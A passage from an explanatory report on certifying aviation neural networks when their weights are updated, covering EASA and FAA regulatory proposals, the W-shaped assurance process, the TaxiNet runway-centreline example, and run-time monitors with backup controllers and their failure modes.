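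The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard to support its own rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their oversight. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these general requirements to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the second proposal had yet to appear and EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first.

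EASA also publishes guidance as concept papers. The latest draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no person present. These papers set objectives but do not settle how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods a maker should use.

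Until the rules are ready, both authorities deal with applications one at a time. EASA said it would initially accept only networks below levels A and B. The FAA started with a level D function from Collins Aerospace, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and it and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. The network had to meet all the requirements for its level even though it was only one part of a larger program.

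### One update through the W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to design and code, and the right side goes up through the matching tests. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended this to a W, in which the maker verifies a network after training and again on the aircraft's computer. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) applies the process to a system that detects other aircraft in camera images.

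Suppose a network of this kind is in service with frozen weights, and its maker finds that it often misses white gliders against snow and proposes new weights to correct this. The table follows the steps of the W.

| Step | What the maker does for the update |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Checks that they include gliders over snow |
| Data management | Collects and labels new images, and keeps training and test images apart |
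| Learning process management | Chooses the measures, the candidate designs and the training set-up |
| Training | Trains the candidates and selects one using validation images |
| Learning process verification | Measures the selected network on test images and studies its failures |
| Implementation | Converts the network for the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification | Checks accuracy, running time and memory use on that computer |
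| Independent data and learning verification | Confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly |
| Requirements verification | Tests the complete system |

When a network's weights change, the maker first needs an impact analysis to decide which of the old evidence still applies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires the same analysis when the aircraft's computer or the development tools change. If the network keeps its size and layout, it performs the same number of multiplications, so earlier measurements of running time and memory use should still hold. The old accuracy results no longer apply, because a changed weight can affect the network's output on any image. If the maker studied failures on the old test images to plan the update, it also needs new ones.

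Conversion and rounding can change the network's answers, but the maker can carry over the test result with a simple bound:

detection rate on the aircraft ≥ detection rate after training − share of answers that differ.

If the trained network detects 96% of aircraft and the converted one answers differently in at most 0.2% of those cases, the converted network detects at least 95.8%. By the rule of three, 1,500 images with no difference are enough to support the 0.2% limit. The maker only compares the two networks' answers and doesn't have to label the images, so this check can use far more images than the accuracy test. Under the draft standard, the maker has to compare the answers in the integrated system, because testing a single software or hardware item cannot establish how closely they match.

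Tests of the complete system can reveal errors that do not show up in the detection rate. Detection systems usually pass their results to tracking software, which follows an aircraft from one image to the next. Suppose the tracker loses an aircraft after five misses in a row, and the old and new networks both miss 10% of the time. If the old network's misses are independent, the probability that it misses an aircraft in five given consecutive images is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the new network misses the same 10% of aircraft in every image, the tracker never receives a detection of those aircraft.

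Cima and colleagues list no step that compares the new version with the previous one. The new weights could detect the gliders over snow, miss some aircraft against cloud that the old weights detected, and still meet every threshold. To catch this, a maker would have to add a count of new errors.

### An argument for a network nobody can read

The W-shaped process replaces part of DO-178C's documentation with evidence about data and training. The approach that Paul and colleagues developed for the FAA requires the maker to argue that a system has three overarching properties, which are intent, correctness and innocuity. The maker must support each premise of the argument with evidence, but the approach does not prescribe a process.

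One example is an imaginary level A system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of the runway after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each connected to its own unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between them. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

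Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In ordinary software, engineers can find the code that no requirement calls for and examine what it does. A network has no separate parts of this kind, so Paul and colleagues argue from its behaviour instead:

1. The maker lists every behaviour of the network component that could contribute to unacceptable harm. This includes an ordinary wrong answer to an ordinary image.
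2. For each behaviour on the list, a requirement on the component itself or on equipment that receives its output has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
3. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone understands what that part does.

One requirement in the example is that the training data include every known natural variation that could affect the output. Another is that the flight management system announce a failure when the results from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

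The logic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for a real-world system. They also leave open how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to detect its failures during use. The report therefore provides a framework for approval, but not the evidence to justify approving this system at level A.

The framework makes updates easier because the list and the requirements describe behaviour, so they can stay largely the same when the weights change. The maker has to replace the evidence that depends on the weights. Paul and colleagues would verify the network after training and again on the aircraft's computer, using data that the development team has not seen.

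### What changed weights did to a taxiing network

The network in the example is real, though its images come from a flight simulator. It is one of a family of taxiing networks often called TaxiNet. Software shrinks each camera image to 8 × 16 pixels, and a network with about 2,300 weights estimates the aircraft's position and heading. Paul and colleagues report an error score for each of five versions with the same design but trained on different images. The score combines the squared errors of both estimates, so lower is better.

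| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning only | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast only | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

If an aircraft had the overcast version and the maker replaced its weights with those of the version trained on all four conditions, the error at night would fall by 80%. However, the error in overcast weather would more than double.

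The version trained on all the data is still several times worse at night than by day. The input filter would not protect the aircraft, because the training data include night images, so the filter should accept them as normal. The errors are measured on single images, so they do not show how well an aircraft would stay on the runway.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the weights

A run-time monitor with a backup controller can protect the aircraft from some of the network's errors without anyone having to find them. The monitor switches control to the backup when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Both the monitor and the backup can be ordinary software, which the maker can verify under DO-178C.

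Suppose that the aircraft must stay within 20 metres of the centreline and cannot drift sideways faster than 3 metres a second. The monitor takes up to 1 second to detect a problem and hand over. The backup then needs 3 seconds to stop the drift, which slows steadily to zero. The aircraft can therefore move another 3 metres before the handover and 4.5 metres after it, so the monitor has to act when the distance from the centreline reaches

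20 − (3 × 1) − (½ × 3 × 3) = 12.5 metres.

The network's weights do not appear in this calculation. Even a network with random weights could not steer the aircraft past the limit, though the backup would do most of the steering. The maker does not have to prove this property again after an update if the assumptions still hold. One assumption is that something other than the network, such as a fixed limit on steering commands, enforces the maximum drift.

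### When the monitor or the backup fails

The guarantee fails if the monitor cannot detect the hazard. If the monitor takes the aircraft's position from the network, and new weights shift that estimate by 10 metres, it may not act until the aircraft is 22.5 metres from the centreline. The monitor therefore needs an independent source of position, such as satellite navigation. It also protects only against what it measures, so a monitor of runway position would not detect another aircraft ahead.

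A missed aircraft is a harder case, because the monitor would need another way to detect it. Cima and colleagues believe that any performance guarantee requires checking that inputs resemble those expected during development. But a network can also give a wrong answer to a familiar image, which this check would not catch.

Comparing several copies has a similar weakness. Suppose each of the three runway units is wrong on one landing in 1,000. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together on about three landings in a million. If a tenth of the errors affect all three units at once, this happens on at least one landing in 10,000. Shared errors are likely when all three units have the same weights, since one bad update changes them all. The rule in the runway example also triggers only when all three results disagree, so two units that agree on a wrong position would not trigger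 it.

A backup can also take over too late. Paul and colleagues do not say how long each cycle in their ten-cycle rule lasts. At 20 cycles a second, ten cycles take half a second, and the aircraft in the calculation above could drift 1.5 metres in that time. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images, it could drift 30 metres and leave the runway before the alarm.

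Even with a timely alarm, the aircraft needs something that can replace the network. Paul and colleagues classify losing the steering function as catastrophic, just like steering wrongly. A pilot might take over, but EASA cautions that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. An aircraft without a pilot needs a backup that can finish the landing.

Backups can fail too, so safety still depends on how often the network's weights lead to a handover. If the network triggers a handover on one landing in 10,000, and the backup fails in one handover in 100,000, both happen on one landing in a billion. An update that makes handovers 100 times more common raises this to one in ten million, even if the monitor works perfectly. The maker therefore has to measure the handover rate for each new set of weights. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is still below one in 10,000 would take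 about 30,000 simulated landings without a handover.
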